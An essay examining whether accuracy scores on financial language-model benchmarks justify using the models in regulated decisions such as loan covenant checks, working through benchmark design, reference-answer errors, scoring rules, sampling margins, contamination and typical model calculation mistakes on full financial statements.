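# Benchmark accuracy and the use of language models in regulated financial decisions

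## From a test score to a regulated decision

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and they have become good at answering questions about company accounts, which matters a great deal to banks. Researchers and developers measure this skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with recorded answers. Banks, lenders and investment advisers want to use the same models in work where the law or a public supervisor sets duties for the institution. Whether a high benchmark score is good enough evidence to justify that use depends on several assumptions, which people who quote the score seldom state.

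### Models, benchmarks and filings

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. It produces a company's profit figure the same way it produces prose, so a wrong figure can read as fluently as a right one.

Developers therefore tend to surround the model with other software. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools such as search, code or spreadsheets. To find a company's debt ratio, an agent might look for the latest accounts, open them, copy two figures into a spreadsheet and write the formula, choosing each step based on the last. The templates in *Agents for financial services*, a product announcement from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, include written instructions and domain knowledge, controlled access to data, and extra models for sub-tasks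 such as checking the method. A bank that buys such a system gets much more than the model, but most benchmark scores are for the model alone.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a problem that specifies what to predict, a standard dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In finance, the model usually has to predict a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers recorded as correct but which can be wrong. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly under a stated scoring rule.

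Many of the questions concern company filings, the reports that companies must submit to a public authority, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the United States. A filing reports some amounts, like debt, as of a date and others, like earnings, over a period. An annual report covers twelve months, but an interim report often covers only the year so far, so anyone who wants figures for the latest twelve months partway through a year has to combine several documents. According to *Fin-RATE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark on SEC filings, a model has to combine information across documents, periods and companies to understand them, which is much harder than finding one fact.

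A regulated decision, such as refusing someone credit, giving investment advice or publishing accounts, is one for which the law or a supervisor sets duties. The duties apply to the decision and to the institution that makes it, so an analyst who calculates a financial ratio used in such a decision purely out of curiosity does not have to explain it to anyone.

### What financial firms use the models for

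The broadest count comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 628 organisations, 352 of them financial firms. Of the firms that answered, 81% were adopting AI at some level. In fraud detection, 57% were at least piloting it, as were 54% in credit risk and underwriting, though most of the credit projects were still pilots. The survey covers AI of every kind, and lenders used statistical scoring long before language models existed, so the credit figure doesn't show how many lenders use language models in any part of lending. The figures for agents are more relevant, with 52% of firms at least piloting them and 23% past the pilot stage.

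Supervisors see a similar spread. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a European Central Bank representative, said that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI. Generative AI, which includes language models, was spreading mainly in IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support. None of these uses is a lending decision, but lending decisions rely on documents. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), written by people who validate such systems at the consultancy Prometeia, lists extracting information for credit and lending among the uses already in real workflows.

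Some banks have moved closer to the decision itself. China's Bank of Communications uses agents for credit approval, the release of loans and the monitoring of borrowers afterwards, according to 金融界's *你的贷款审查，可能已经交给AI了？* (2026), a news report on Chinese banks' half-year results. One agent checks invoices and trade documents before the bank releases money. The bank's vice-president said it had cut review time by more than 30%, but the report gives no error rate. In the United States, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) described large banks using agents in trading, treasury and wealth management.

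AI developers are marketing their models heavily to financial firms. In September 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, a tool for investment bankers that connects its GPT-6 Astra model to data from firms such as PitchBook, as Lucy reported in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (2026). Anthropic had released ten finance agents in May, when Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was already in production at JPMorganChase. Anthropic's announcement recommended using the agents with its model Claude Opus 4.7 and promoted that model's score of 64.37% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, a benchmark of analyst tasks. It also stated that users review and approve the work before anyone files it or acts on it. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top American regulators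 are questioning banks about their use of advanced models. They also report that European supervisors, worried that rapid advances in AI could cause disruption, are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

### A loan with a condition attached

Suppose a bank has lent money to a company on condition that the company's debt stays below 4.0 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). Lenders treat EBITDA as a rough measure of what a business generates before it pays its lenders and its taxes. If the company breaks this condition, called a covenant, the bank typically gains the right to renegotiate, charge more or demand its money back.

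In the summer of 2026, the company has just published its half-year accounts. It has 380 million of debt. It earned 46 million in the first half of 2026, 104 million in all of 2025, and 50 million in the first half of 2025. Has it met the condition?

The covenant uses earnings for the latest year, July 2025 to June 2026, which no single filing reports. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year leaves 104 − 50 = 54, and adding the first half of 2026 gives 54 + 46 = 100. Analysts call this figure trailing-twelve-month earnings. Debt of 380 divided by earnings of 100 is a ratio of 3.8, so the borrower complies.

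There is a quicker way, which is to double the half-year figure.

| Earnings figure | How to get it | Debt ÷ earnings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing twelve months | 46 + 104 − 50 = 100 | 3.80 | Complies |
| First half of 2026, doubled | 46 × 2 = 92 | 4.13 | Breach |
| Whole of 2025 | 104 | 3.65 | Complies |

Doubling the half-year earnings makes a compliant borrower appear to be in default. Twice 46 is 92, and 380 divided by 92 is 4.13, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. The mistake is to assume that the two halves of the year are alike, when this company earned 50 in the first half of 2025 and 54 in the second. The margin is also thin, because with debt of 380 the company needs earnings of more than 95 to comply, and the two methods give figures on either side of that threshold. For a business that earns more in the first half, doubling would overstate earnings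 and could hide a real breach.

In the last row, using the 2025 accounts gives the right verdict but the wrong ratio, because the figures are six months out of date. A benchmark that tested only whether the borrower complies would mark this answer correct.

A student who wrongly answers 4.13 loses a mark, but a bank that acts on that figure may withdraw credit from a healthy company and may also record the loan at the wrong risk grade in its books.

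### The argument in five premises

The case for letting a model do this check often comes in one sentence: it scores well on financial tests, so it can do the job. Few people would defend the sentence exactly as it stands. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general relation as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A stands for the additional assumptions without which the conclusion does not follow. For a regulated decision, A comes to something like this:

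1. The score is a correct measurement.
2. The test resembles the job.
3. The institution can notice failures.
4. The remaining errors cost less than the benefit.
5. The institution can still meet its duties.

If all five hold, the institution may use the model for that decision.

Correct measurement first requires that the reference answers are right and that the scoring rule accepts 3.8 and rejects 4.13. Freiesleben and Zezulka add three statistical conditions. The evaluation questions must be independent of the model, which must not have trained on them, for instance; they must be independent draws from one population; and there must be enough of them. Even with 100 questions, a model that gets 90 right has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way from sampling alone. Meeting the three conditions supports only an estimate of how the model would do on more questions of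 the same kind.

Applying a test score to a bank's loan files requires the premise that the test resembles that work. Measurement theorists have names for the ways this premise can fail, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies to AI agents. Content validity concerns whether a test covers the whole skill or only the part that is easy to measure, and predictive criterion validity concerns whether the score forecasts performance in actual use. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty through rival descriptions, with examples from legal work. The same problem arises in finance, where a run of correct answers fits both "good at analysing companies" and "good at questions where somebody has already found the right page". These descriptions imply different results only when the covenant check arrives with three filings and a loan contract.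 Practitioners already dispute the premise. Staff at the bank BNY wrote in *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (Flanagan, Das and colleagues, 2025) that many widespread benchmarks fail to generalise to industrial use.

No one expects a model to be free of errors. The premise about noticing concerns whether those errors are caught. The model might decline to answer or reply that the information is insufficient. Software might compare the ratio with last quarter's, or a human reviewer might ask where the 92 came from. Anthropic's assurance that users approve the work relies on human review, and its value depends on how often those users would catch an error like the 4.13.

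Whatever slips through has a price. In the simplest form, the premise about cost requires

p × (1 − d) × L + K < B

where p is the share of cases the system gets wrong, d the share of those errors that someone notices in time, L the average loss from an error that nobody notices, K the cost of checking each case and B the benefit per case compared with the way the bank does the job now. If the system errs in 5% of 1,000 covenant checks and reviewers catch four errors in five, ten wrong verdicts get through. Whether ten is tolerable depends on L, and an average can mislead here, because a false alarm that a phone call clears up and a missed default are very different losses. The inequality also shows how much the benchmark leaves out. At best it helps to estimate p.

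The duties are a separate premise because a net benefit does not satisfy them. A bank that saves money on average may still have to give a particular borrower a reason, or give its supervisor a record of how it reached the decision. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) distinguishes answering a finance question correctly from producing an output that a regulated process can accept. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, lists the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene as matters for a bank to settle in addition to what an agent can do. Regulators and firms also differ on who is responsible for a failure. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of firms. The firms' most common answer, at 35%, was that it depends on the case.

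Reynolds argues that separate evidence for each premise is still not quite enough, because the studies may concern different systems, people or conditions. He writes this as Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁), meaning that good grounds (warrant) for each of two steps do not amount to good grounds for the two in sequence. In his legal example, vendors advertised research tools as free of invented content, citing how they had built them, but a later evaluation found such content in more than 17% of queries. The loan could go wrong in the same way. A lender might rely on a benchmark showing that a model reads filings well and a trial at another bank showing that senior analysts catch most errors in credit memos, then give the covenant checks to an agent built on a newer model and have a junior analyst review them.

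## What an accuracy figure on a financial benchmark measures

Financial benchmarks have had trouble with the conditions for a correct measurement, starting with how people write the questions.

### How people write and mark the questions

Many current tests of financial calculation derive from two datasets published in 2021. For one of them, *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals and gave them single pages from the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies. They wrote questions that needed a calculation, set out each calculation as a program of at most five steps, and marked the sentences and table rows that supplied the numbers. The dataset has 8,281 questions, 59% of which take a single step.

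One question is how the number of shares vested under Garmin's option scheme changed from 2005 to 2006, considering the average fair value of the options. The program divides 9,413, the total fair value of shares vested in 2006, by 20.01, the average fair value of an option granted that year, and gets about 470. The same division for 2005 (8,249 ÷ 9.48) gives about 870, so the change is about −400. Options usually vest some years after the company grants them, so the 2006 grant value is the wrong divisor for most shares that vested in 2006. But a response that gave this objection instead of an answer would get no mark.

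Chen and colleagues scored models by execution accuracy, the share of questions with the right final number, and by program accuracy, the share where the steps are mathematically equivalent to the recorded ones. They noted that execution accuracy tends to overstate a model's ability, because a wrong calculation can produce the right number, while program accuracy marks correct calculations wrong if they aren't equivalent to the recorded one. They also paid two other finance professionals to answer 200 of the questions, and these experts matched the recorded answers 91.16% of the time on average. The other 9% or so includes the experts' own errors, ambiguous questions and mistakes in the recorded answers, which a model would have to reproduce to score 100%.

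*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions on tables from financial reports and the paragraphs around them, and it treats the unit as part of the answer. In one report, Microsoft's total revenue appears in the table as 125,843 million dollars, while its commercial cloud revenue appears in the text as 38.1 billion. A model has to put both figures on the same scale to calculate the cloud share, which is 30.28%.

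### One fund, two right answers

*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,238 problems, of which 908 are new. The other 1,330 come from four public test sets, two of them derived from FinQA and TAT-QA. To make the new problems, the researchers had GPT-4o turn articles from the online encyclopedia Investopedia into short programs for financial calculations, then write questions and solutions around the more complex programs. Eight graduate students and two holders of the CFA, a professional qualification for investment analysts, reviewed the results.

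Tang and colleagues ranked the problems by a formula, ln(o) + ln(l + p), where o is the number of arithmetic operators in the solution program, l the number of lines and p the number of pairs of parentheses. The top 238 problems form the hard set. The formula measures how long a calculation is. Checking the loan covenant takes three operations and perhaps five lines of code, so its difficulty score is ln 3 + ln 5, or about 2.7, slightly under the medium set's average of 3.00. The score does not reflect the tricky part of that check, which is knowing to use earnings for the trailing twelve months. Every question supplies all the information required, so Tang and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on a model's precision.

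OpenAI's o1 had the best result on the hard set, 89.1%, when it wrote a program for a computer to run. It scored 81.1% when it worked through the calculations in prose, so its score depended on whether the program or the model did the arithmetic.

One question concerns a hedge fund that starts with 120 million dollars and earns 35% in a year. The fund charges a management fee of 2% of year-end assets and a 20% incentive fee on its returns, which it calculates after deducting the management fee. The question asks for the investor's net return, given a 5% "hurdle rate before incentive fee collection starts", a phrase that can be read in two ways.

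| Millions of dollars | Fee on profit above the hurdle | Fee on all profit once past the hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end assets | 162.00 | 162.00 |
| Management fee (2%) | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Profit after management fee | 38.76 | 38.76 |
| Profit subject to incentive fee | 32.76 | 38.76 |
| Incentive fee (20%) | 6.55 | 7.75 |
| Investor's net return | 32.21 | 31.01 |

The reference answer is 32.21, but the question's wording fits either a hard or a soft hurdle, and real funds use both. Tang and colleagues accept answers within 0.2% of the reference, here roughly 32.15 to 32.27, so 31.01, the answer under the other reading, counts as wrong. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of financial questions that leave something open, uses the term "silent reading" for an answer like 31.01 given without comment. If the model names the assumption it used, that is a flag. A flag earns nothing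 on FinanceReasoning, which scores only the final number, although an investor would want to know that 1.2 million dollars depends on the type of hurdle.

Retail banking has the same problem. *BankMathBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about how much a saver receives after paying in 500,000 Korean won every month for two years at 5.2% compound interest. With monthly compounding, the answer is about 12.62 million won if the payments arrive at the end of each month and 12.67 million if they arrive at the start. These amounts differ by 0.4%, but the scoring rule requires an exact match. To check the reference answers, Lee and colleagues kept only questions for which two machine-written solutions agreed, then had two bankers review them. The agreement check alone would not catch an ambiguous question if both solutions made the same unstated assumption, which can easily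 happen.

Under exact matching, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all now old models, got about 70% of the basic English questions right and between 6% and 10% of the advanced ones. Arithmetic accounts for some of the errors. A small model that Lee and colleagues had trained on such questions improved from 64.2% to 83.5% on the basic set when software did the calculations.

### Errors in the answers and in the marking

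Tang and colleagues checked every item in the four public test sets before reusing them. They corrected 95 of the 1,330 reference answers, about 7%, and reworded another 113 questions that were unclear or impossible to answer. Then they retested two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the general model V3 and the reasoning model R1.

| Test set | Items | Items changed | V3 before → after | R1 before → after |
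|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 14.21% | 61.76% → 85.41% | 60.88% → 87.42% |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 9.72% | 89.24% → 91.67% | 89.58% → 93.75% |
| FinCode | 47 | 14.89% | 80.85% → 87.72% | 82.98% → 95.74% |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 30.00% | 58.50% → 59.50% | 71.00% → 83.50% |

One of the corrected answers concerned an investor who buys a bond at 89.45 per 100 of face value, collects 6 a year and sells after four years. The recorded yield was 3.77%, which can't be right because the yearly payment alone is 6.7% of the purchase price and the investor sells the bond for more than it cost. The recorded program had calculated the 6% payment on the purchase price instead of the face value. The correct answer is 8.71%, but any model that gave it before the correction was marked wrong.

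The jump in V3's score on CodeFinQA is too large for the corrections to explain. The score rose by 23.65 points, but only 14.21% of the items changed. Even if V3 had failed all of those items before and passed all of them afterwards, at least 9.4 points of the gain must come from elsewhere. The scoring rule also changed, from allowing an error of 1% to allowing 0.2%, but a stricter rule by itself can only lower a score. However, the questions now also state the expected unit, percentage format, sign and number of decimal places, so a model is less likely to fail by answering 0.058 when the reference is 5.8.

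Tang and colleagues do not split the gain between these causes, so the explanation is an inference, though other work on FinQA supports it. *Fin-R1* (2025), which tests a finance model on FinQA, uses a language model to mark answers because a correct answer can differ from the reference in format or decimal places. V3's accuracy on CodeFinQA can therefore be quoted as 62% under the old rules or 85% under the new ones. The ranking also depends on the rules, since R1 was slightly behind V3 under the old ones and two points ahead under the new ones.

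Loose marking causes the opposite error, giving credit for wrong answers. FinanceMath's original rule ignored units and signs, so a loss and a profit of the same size earned the same mark. *NumTrace* (2026) tests whether financial agents attach their figures to the right account and period. A review of its automatic scorer found 18 types of mistake, such as treating a refusal as a missing answer. After the scorer was corrected, a financial analyst rechecked a sample of 420 items against the filings and put the pass rate at 88.0%, compared with the scorer's 90.6%.

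The way people look for errors in a benchmark determines which ones they find. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested several models on 2,967 questions about annual reports. Spörer reviewed by hand every answer that the automatic judge rejected and revised 82 reference answers, 67 because they were incomplete and 15 because the source did not support them. This takes less work than checking every reference answer, but it can only find errors in reference answers that at least one model contradicted. If all the models make the same mistake as the annotator, the wrong reference answer stays and the judge marks them all correct.

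Reviewers who checked every item in *FinMMDocR* (2025), a benchmark of questions on long financial documents, revised 494 of 600 draft questions before release, and in 80 cases they had to correct the solution code. Mistakes that survive review can spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from older datasets in newer benchmarks whose makers had assumed the old answers were correct.

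### How many questions are enough

Even with perfect answers and fair marking, a test samples only some of the questions that a model might face. o1's 89.1% is 212 correct answers out of 238. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n questions is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is 0.891 ± 0.040, or about 85% to 93%. An error rate anywhere from 7% to 15% is compatible with the result.

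The improvement since then is smaller than this margin. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for first on the hard set of AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance*, a commercial comparison, with 218 correct answers each (91.6%). GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 212, the same as o1 in 2025. Because the models answered the same questions, any two should be compared only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. If Opus 5.5 was right on 13 questions that GPT-6 Sol missed and wrong on seven that it got, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more questions about one time in four.

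Scores also depend on the test procedure. Tang and colleagues and AIMultiple both had models reason in prose, but o1 scored 81.1% in Tang and colleagues' test and 74.8% in AIMultiple's, a difference of 15 correct answers. On a bond question with a reference answer of 4.92%, Gemini 4 Argon's answer of 4.94% fell outside the 0.2% tolerance but would have passed at 1%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed with 4.92%, but its explanation gave this as about 49 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) instead of 492, so a reader who relied on the explanation would be wrong by a factor of ten.

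Questions about the same document are also less informative than independent ones, because a model that misreads a filing may miss several at once. *FinGREAT* (2026), a classification test on company filings, allows for this by resampling whole filings to calculate intervals. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.8% (interval 90.3% to 95.1%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.6% (interval 86.7% to 92.2%).

These margins are good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but a bank that wants evidence that errors are rare needs far more questions. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it answers n questions in a row correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a model errs less than once in 1,000 cases, the bank therefore needs about 3,000 questions, all answered correctly, or roughly 4,700 if the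 model makes one error. A perfect score on all 238 hard questions would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.3%.

A benchmark can show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 only if its reference answers are also that accurate. If 7% of them are wrong, as in the public test sets before correction, a flawless model would appear to fail about 210 of 3,000 questions, and its score would be no evidence that its error rate is that low.

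### Test questions in the training data

Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where benchmark makers often publish their questions and answers, so a model can easily train on the test. Researchers call this contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found significant contamination in more than 16% of MMLU, a general knowledge test, for Meta's model Llama 2. The paper adds that even restricted benchmarks can leak indirectly, such as when developers train one model on another's output.

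A model may be able to answer a financial question it has never seen because it remembers the figure from its training data. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 on market facts from January 2022 to June 2023, such as the closing price of Nvidia shares on a given day. An answer within 1% earned full credit and one within 3% earned half. The average score on price questions was 85%. Earlier work summarised in *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-4o could recall closing levels of the S&P 500 with an error below 1% for dates covered by its training data, but that its errors were much larger for later dates. FinQA's questions come from S&P 500 companies' reports from 1999 to 2019, so memory could help there too, though a model would usually still have to do the calculation.

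Memorisation is hard to prove from the outside. One method, which *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies to finance, is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to restore it. Nothing in the question determines the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that succeeds has probably seen the question before. Models restored the hidden option less often on newly generated questions about corporate and personal finance than on existing benchmarks.

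Spörer kept his reference answers off the web until publication and then looked for signs of leakage. The twenty models averaged 77.9% when the search software supplied the passages needed to answer, and 12.0% on the 575 questions where it did not. Models that had memorised the answers would not have dropped so far. Leakage is harder to dismiss for four of the most recent models, which scored 20% to 29% without adequate passages, compared with 12% to 13% for the two Claude models. Spörer attributes this mostly to better use of partial information but does not rule out leakage. His published accuracy figures leave out the questions where the search failed. Including them lowers the average to about 65% across all 2,967 questions.

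Tang and colleagues published every FinanceReasoning problem, so AIMultiple warns that its scores can't establish how models handle unseen questions. The best models have stalled near 92%, which is some evidence that they haven't memorised all the published answers, because a model that had would reproduce the faulty ones too and score close to 100%. Partial memorisation would be much harder to detect.

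### A benchmark that stopped at 73%

Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk. Vals AI's *CorpFin* tests models on credit agreements, the contracts that contain covenants like the one on the 380 million loan. Its 858 test questions, which Vals AI never shares, cover 43 agreements, often more than 200 pages long. A typical question asks for the net leverage ratio below which the borrower may pay shareholders and make investments without limit, and the expected answer is 3.25 to 1.00.

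In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.19%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 71.83%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark, saying that performance has saturated, meaning that new models no longer improve much. Vals AI does not explain why scores levelled off so far below 100%.

Models may really get a quarter of these questions wrong. The hardest ones require combining definitions from distant parts of a contract, and one version of the test supplies only as much of the agreement as fits in the model's context window, starting from page one, so the answer may be missing. If this is the main reason for the score, a lender should be wary of letting a model read its covenants unchecked.

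The other possibility is that many of the lost marks do not reflect errors. Some questions ask for an opinion, such as whether a contract defines EBITDA in an unusual way, and two experienced lenders could disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers. It is older than many of the models it grades, and it may reject good answers that differ from the recorded one.

The ranking favours this second explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.38%, four points below its predecessor GPT-5.5 and barely above the much older GPT-4.1, although it gets 90% of FinanceReasoning's hard questions right. If a better model scores no higher on a test, the test is probably measuring something besides skill at that level. The leading models also score close together on public financial benchmarks, while the exam-style questions in *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) separate them more clearly.

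Experts could settle the matter by rereading the questions that all the strong models missed. For CorpFin, only Vals AI can do this, because the 858 test questions behind the published scores are secret. Outsiders can request 20 sample questions and buy a separate set of 340. Tang and colleagues could correct 95 reference answers because the four test sets were public, but public test sets are more likely to end up in training data. A lender with its own loan agreements can avoid this trade-off by writing its own questions, keeping them private and having its analysts recheck every reference answer that differs from the models' answers.

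## Full financial statements instead of short extracts

An analyst checking a loan covenant starts with complete accounts, usually several sets, and much of the work is finding the right figures. Most older benchmarks don't test this step. The average question in FinQA comes with about 1,000 tokens of text (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads), and in TAT-QA with about 590, because annotators had already extracted the relevant part. Scores on such extracts are good evidence of how well a model would check a covenant only if models can also handle whole documents, which several teams tested in 2026.

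### A benchmark built from uncropped accounts

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, built FinIndices from the complete balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 829 listed Chinese companies. Because the statements are whole, the average question comes with about 16,200 tokens. The questions cover 384 financial indicators and 28 reporting periods. Some require a single value and others a table of several indicators over several periods, with 7.75 values on average and at most 20. Most of the team work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested.

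A program calculated the reference answers by taking each indicator's formula from an accounting standard or textbook and copying in the figures it requires. To make the questions harder, the team often added financial statements for periods that the calculation doesn't need, and the parent company's statements appear beside those of the whole group.

They also left out reports that some calculations need, so that the only correct answer is that the information is insufficient. One such question asks how much Deshi Shares' operating cash flow grew in the fourth quarter of 2023 compared with the same quarter of 2022. The accounts supplied give 105.9 million yuan for all of 2023 and 4.6 million for all of 2022. Calculating the fourth-quarter figures requires subtracting the first nine months from each annual total, but the nine-month reports are missing. A model that overlooks this might calculate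 full-year growth instead and answer about 2,200%.

Three experts then checked 684 questions. All three agreed on 484, and two of the three agreed on another 171. Tong and colleagues dropped the remaining 29, along with 15 surplus unanswerable questions. This left a test set of 640, with 483 single values and 157 tables.

A table earns credit only if every value in it is right:

S = ∏ 1(g appears in the model's table), taken over every required value g

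The function 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so one missing value makes the whole product zero. A model that gets 19 values out of 20 scores the same as one that gets none. This is harsh, but it suits a table that goes into a credit file, where the reader doesn't know which value is wrong. The rule is lenient about position because it accepts each value anywhere in the table, so a model that put the right numbers in the wrong columns would still pass.

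### Scores with and without the formula

Each model answered the questions with the indicator's formula in the prompt and again without it. These are the percentages correct on the test set:

| Model | Single value, with formula | Table, with formula | Single value, no formula | Table, no formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.61 | 70.70 | 64.90 | 38.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.46 | 65.61 | 65.79 | 38.85 |
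| GPT-5.5 | 77.29 | 66.88 | 60.91 | 34.18 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.53 | 72.82 | 58.18 | 33.97 |

With only 157 tables, each table score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the ranking of these four models on tables is mostly noise. The formula's effect is far larger than that margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed about 111 tables with it and about 60 without it.

Tong and colleagues conclude that models match patterns and lack a deeper grasp of accounting. But some of the gap arises simply because an indicator's name doesn't always reveal its definition. For example, the reference answer to a question about a company's "net income from value changes" is 2.89 million yuan, which includes investment income. A model that used only the line for changes in fair value got a loss of 0.25 million yuan. An accountant unfamiliar with this indicator could easily do the same.

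A loan contract defines its own ratios, so the scores models got when given the formula are the better guide to how they would do on a covenant check, provided the system has already found the definition in the contract. Even with the formula, the best models got about a fifth of the single values and more than a quarter of the tables wrong.

### Wrong periods, wrong companies, wrong lines

Most of the failures that FinIndices works through involve correct arithmetic on the wrong figures. A table for the company Tongdahai required year-on-year growth in net assets. The balance sheet showed net assets at the end of the period and at the start of the year, but the figure for the same date a year earlier was in a different report. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the start-of-year figure and calculated (1,311.76 − 1,355.79) ÷ 1,355.79 = −3.25%. The right answer was −4.22%.

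Tong and colleagues attribute this error to the difficulty of producing a whole table, because Gemini answered the same kind of question correctly when it was asked on its own. But that question was about a different company, so the result could also reflect differences between the two companies' accounts.

The hardest single-value questions combined several periods with accounting knowledge, often to get a figure for the trailing twelve months. Gemini got 59% of them right with the formula, compared with 85% of the questions that only required matching amounts at a date with amounts over a period. The margin of error on the 59% is about 13 points because there were only 56 of the harder questions, but the covenant check on the 380 million loan requires the same kind of calculation.

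The benchmark may be responsible for some of these misses. In a worked example on the company Dongtian Micro, the formula adds up selling, administrative and financial expenses over the trailing twelve months. The published figures for the three are 5.51, 39.07 and −5.39 million yuan, which sum to 39.18 million. The reference answer is 36.06 million, after an adjustment that Tong and colleagues do not explain. A model that followed the formula would give an answer almost 9% too high and score zero.

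Another kind of error comes from mixing amounts at a date with amounts over a period. Return on assets compares a year's profit with the assets that earned it, so the formula divides by the average of the opening and closing assets. Using the accounts of a company called Suneng, a model correctly scaled nine months of profit up to a full year but then divided by the closing assets alone. It got 1.208% instead of 1.217%, a small difference because the assets had barely changed. If they had doubled during the year, the same error would have understated the return by a quarter. Matching these two kinds of amount was the weakest skill on tables, where Gemini got 64% right with the formula and 23% without it.

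Group and parent-company figures are also easy to confuse. Consolidated accounts combine a parent company with its subsidiaries, while the parent's own accounts cover only the parent, so a lender who reads only the parent's accounts can miss the subsidiaries' debt. Some of the equity in the consolidated accounts belongs to outside shareholders of the subsidiaries. The reference answer for Zhixin Precision's tangible net assets is 970 million yuan, calculated by starting from the equity that belongs to the parent's shareholders. A model that started from total equity and also skipped some deductions got 998 million.

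Adding up the wrong lines can cause a larger error. Invested capital is equity plus interest-bearing debt, so calculating it requires separating the liabilities that bear interest from those that don't. Fute Technology's accounts contain more than 30 liability lines. One of them, notes payable of 215 million yuan, sounds like a loan but is usually money owed to suppliers without interest. The correct figure for invested capital is 1,154 million yuan, and a model that counted the notes as interest-bearing debt would get 1,369 million, almost 19% too much.

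A model can also calculate a correct figure and report it under the wrong name. One question asked how much the gross profit of a company called Zhongzhou grew in the third quarter of 2022. The correct answer was 58.49%, but the model answered 202.25%. It had probably picked up the wrong line, because another worked example from Tong and colleagues gives 202.25% as the correct growth in Zhongzhou's operating profit for the same quarter. They say the model divided by nine months of the previous year's profit instead of three, but a larger divisor would have made the growth rate smaller.

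Similar errors occur in longer documents. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), an investment practitioner compared individual AI-written memos with their sources and found events from outside the reporting period, growth rates with the wrong sign or size, and figures from the neighbouring row of a table. The practitioner gave these as examples and did not count how often each occurred.

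### Whether newer models and code would fix this

Tong and colleagues do not mention letting the models run code. On FinanceReasoning, o1 gained eight points when it wrote a program instead of calculating in prose, so code might well have raised the FinIndices scores. Code would have prevented one small model from misplacing a decimal point and reporting working capital of −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16. But it would not have corrected Tongdahai's growth figure, because a program using the same wrong column would also have given −3.25%.

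*FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test on financial spreadsheets, suggests having a model copy out the values one row at a time and a program do all the calculations. The proposal was still hypothetical, but it is plausible because four of the five best models were right every time on one simple lookup. It suits spreadsheets better than full accounts, since "entry enterprise value" is a column heading, while invested capital does not appear in Fute Technology's balance sheet.

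The models in the table above are also no longer the strongest. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index*, and Tong and colleagues tested neither. Newer models probably do better on FinIndices, but the published scores don't show by how much.

FinIndices is also limited to Chinese companies, and about a third of its formulas follow Chinese accounting standards. A model that misclassifies notes payable in their accounts might do better on American filings, which are probably more common in its training data. The benchmark covers only the three main statements, not the notes, where companies explain many of the figures.

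### When every value has to be right

A table is harder to get completely right than any one value in it. If each value is right with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that all n values are right is pⁿ.

| Chance that each value is right | 5 values all right | 10 values all right | 20 values all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

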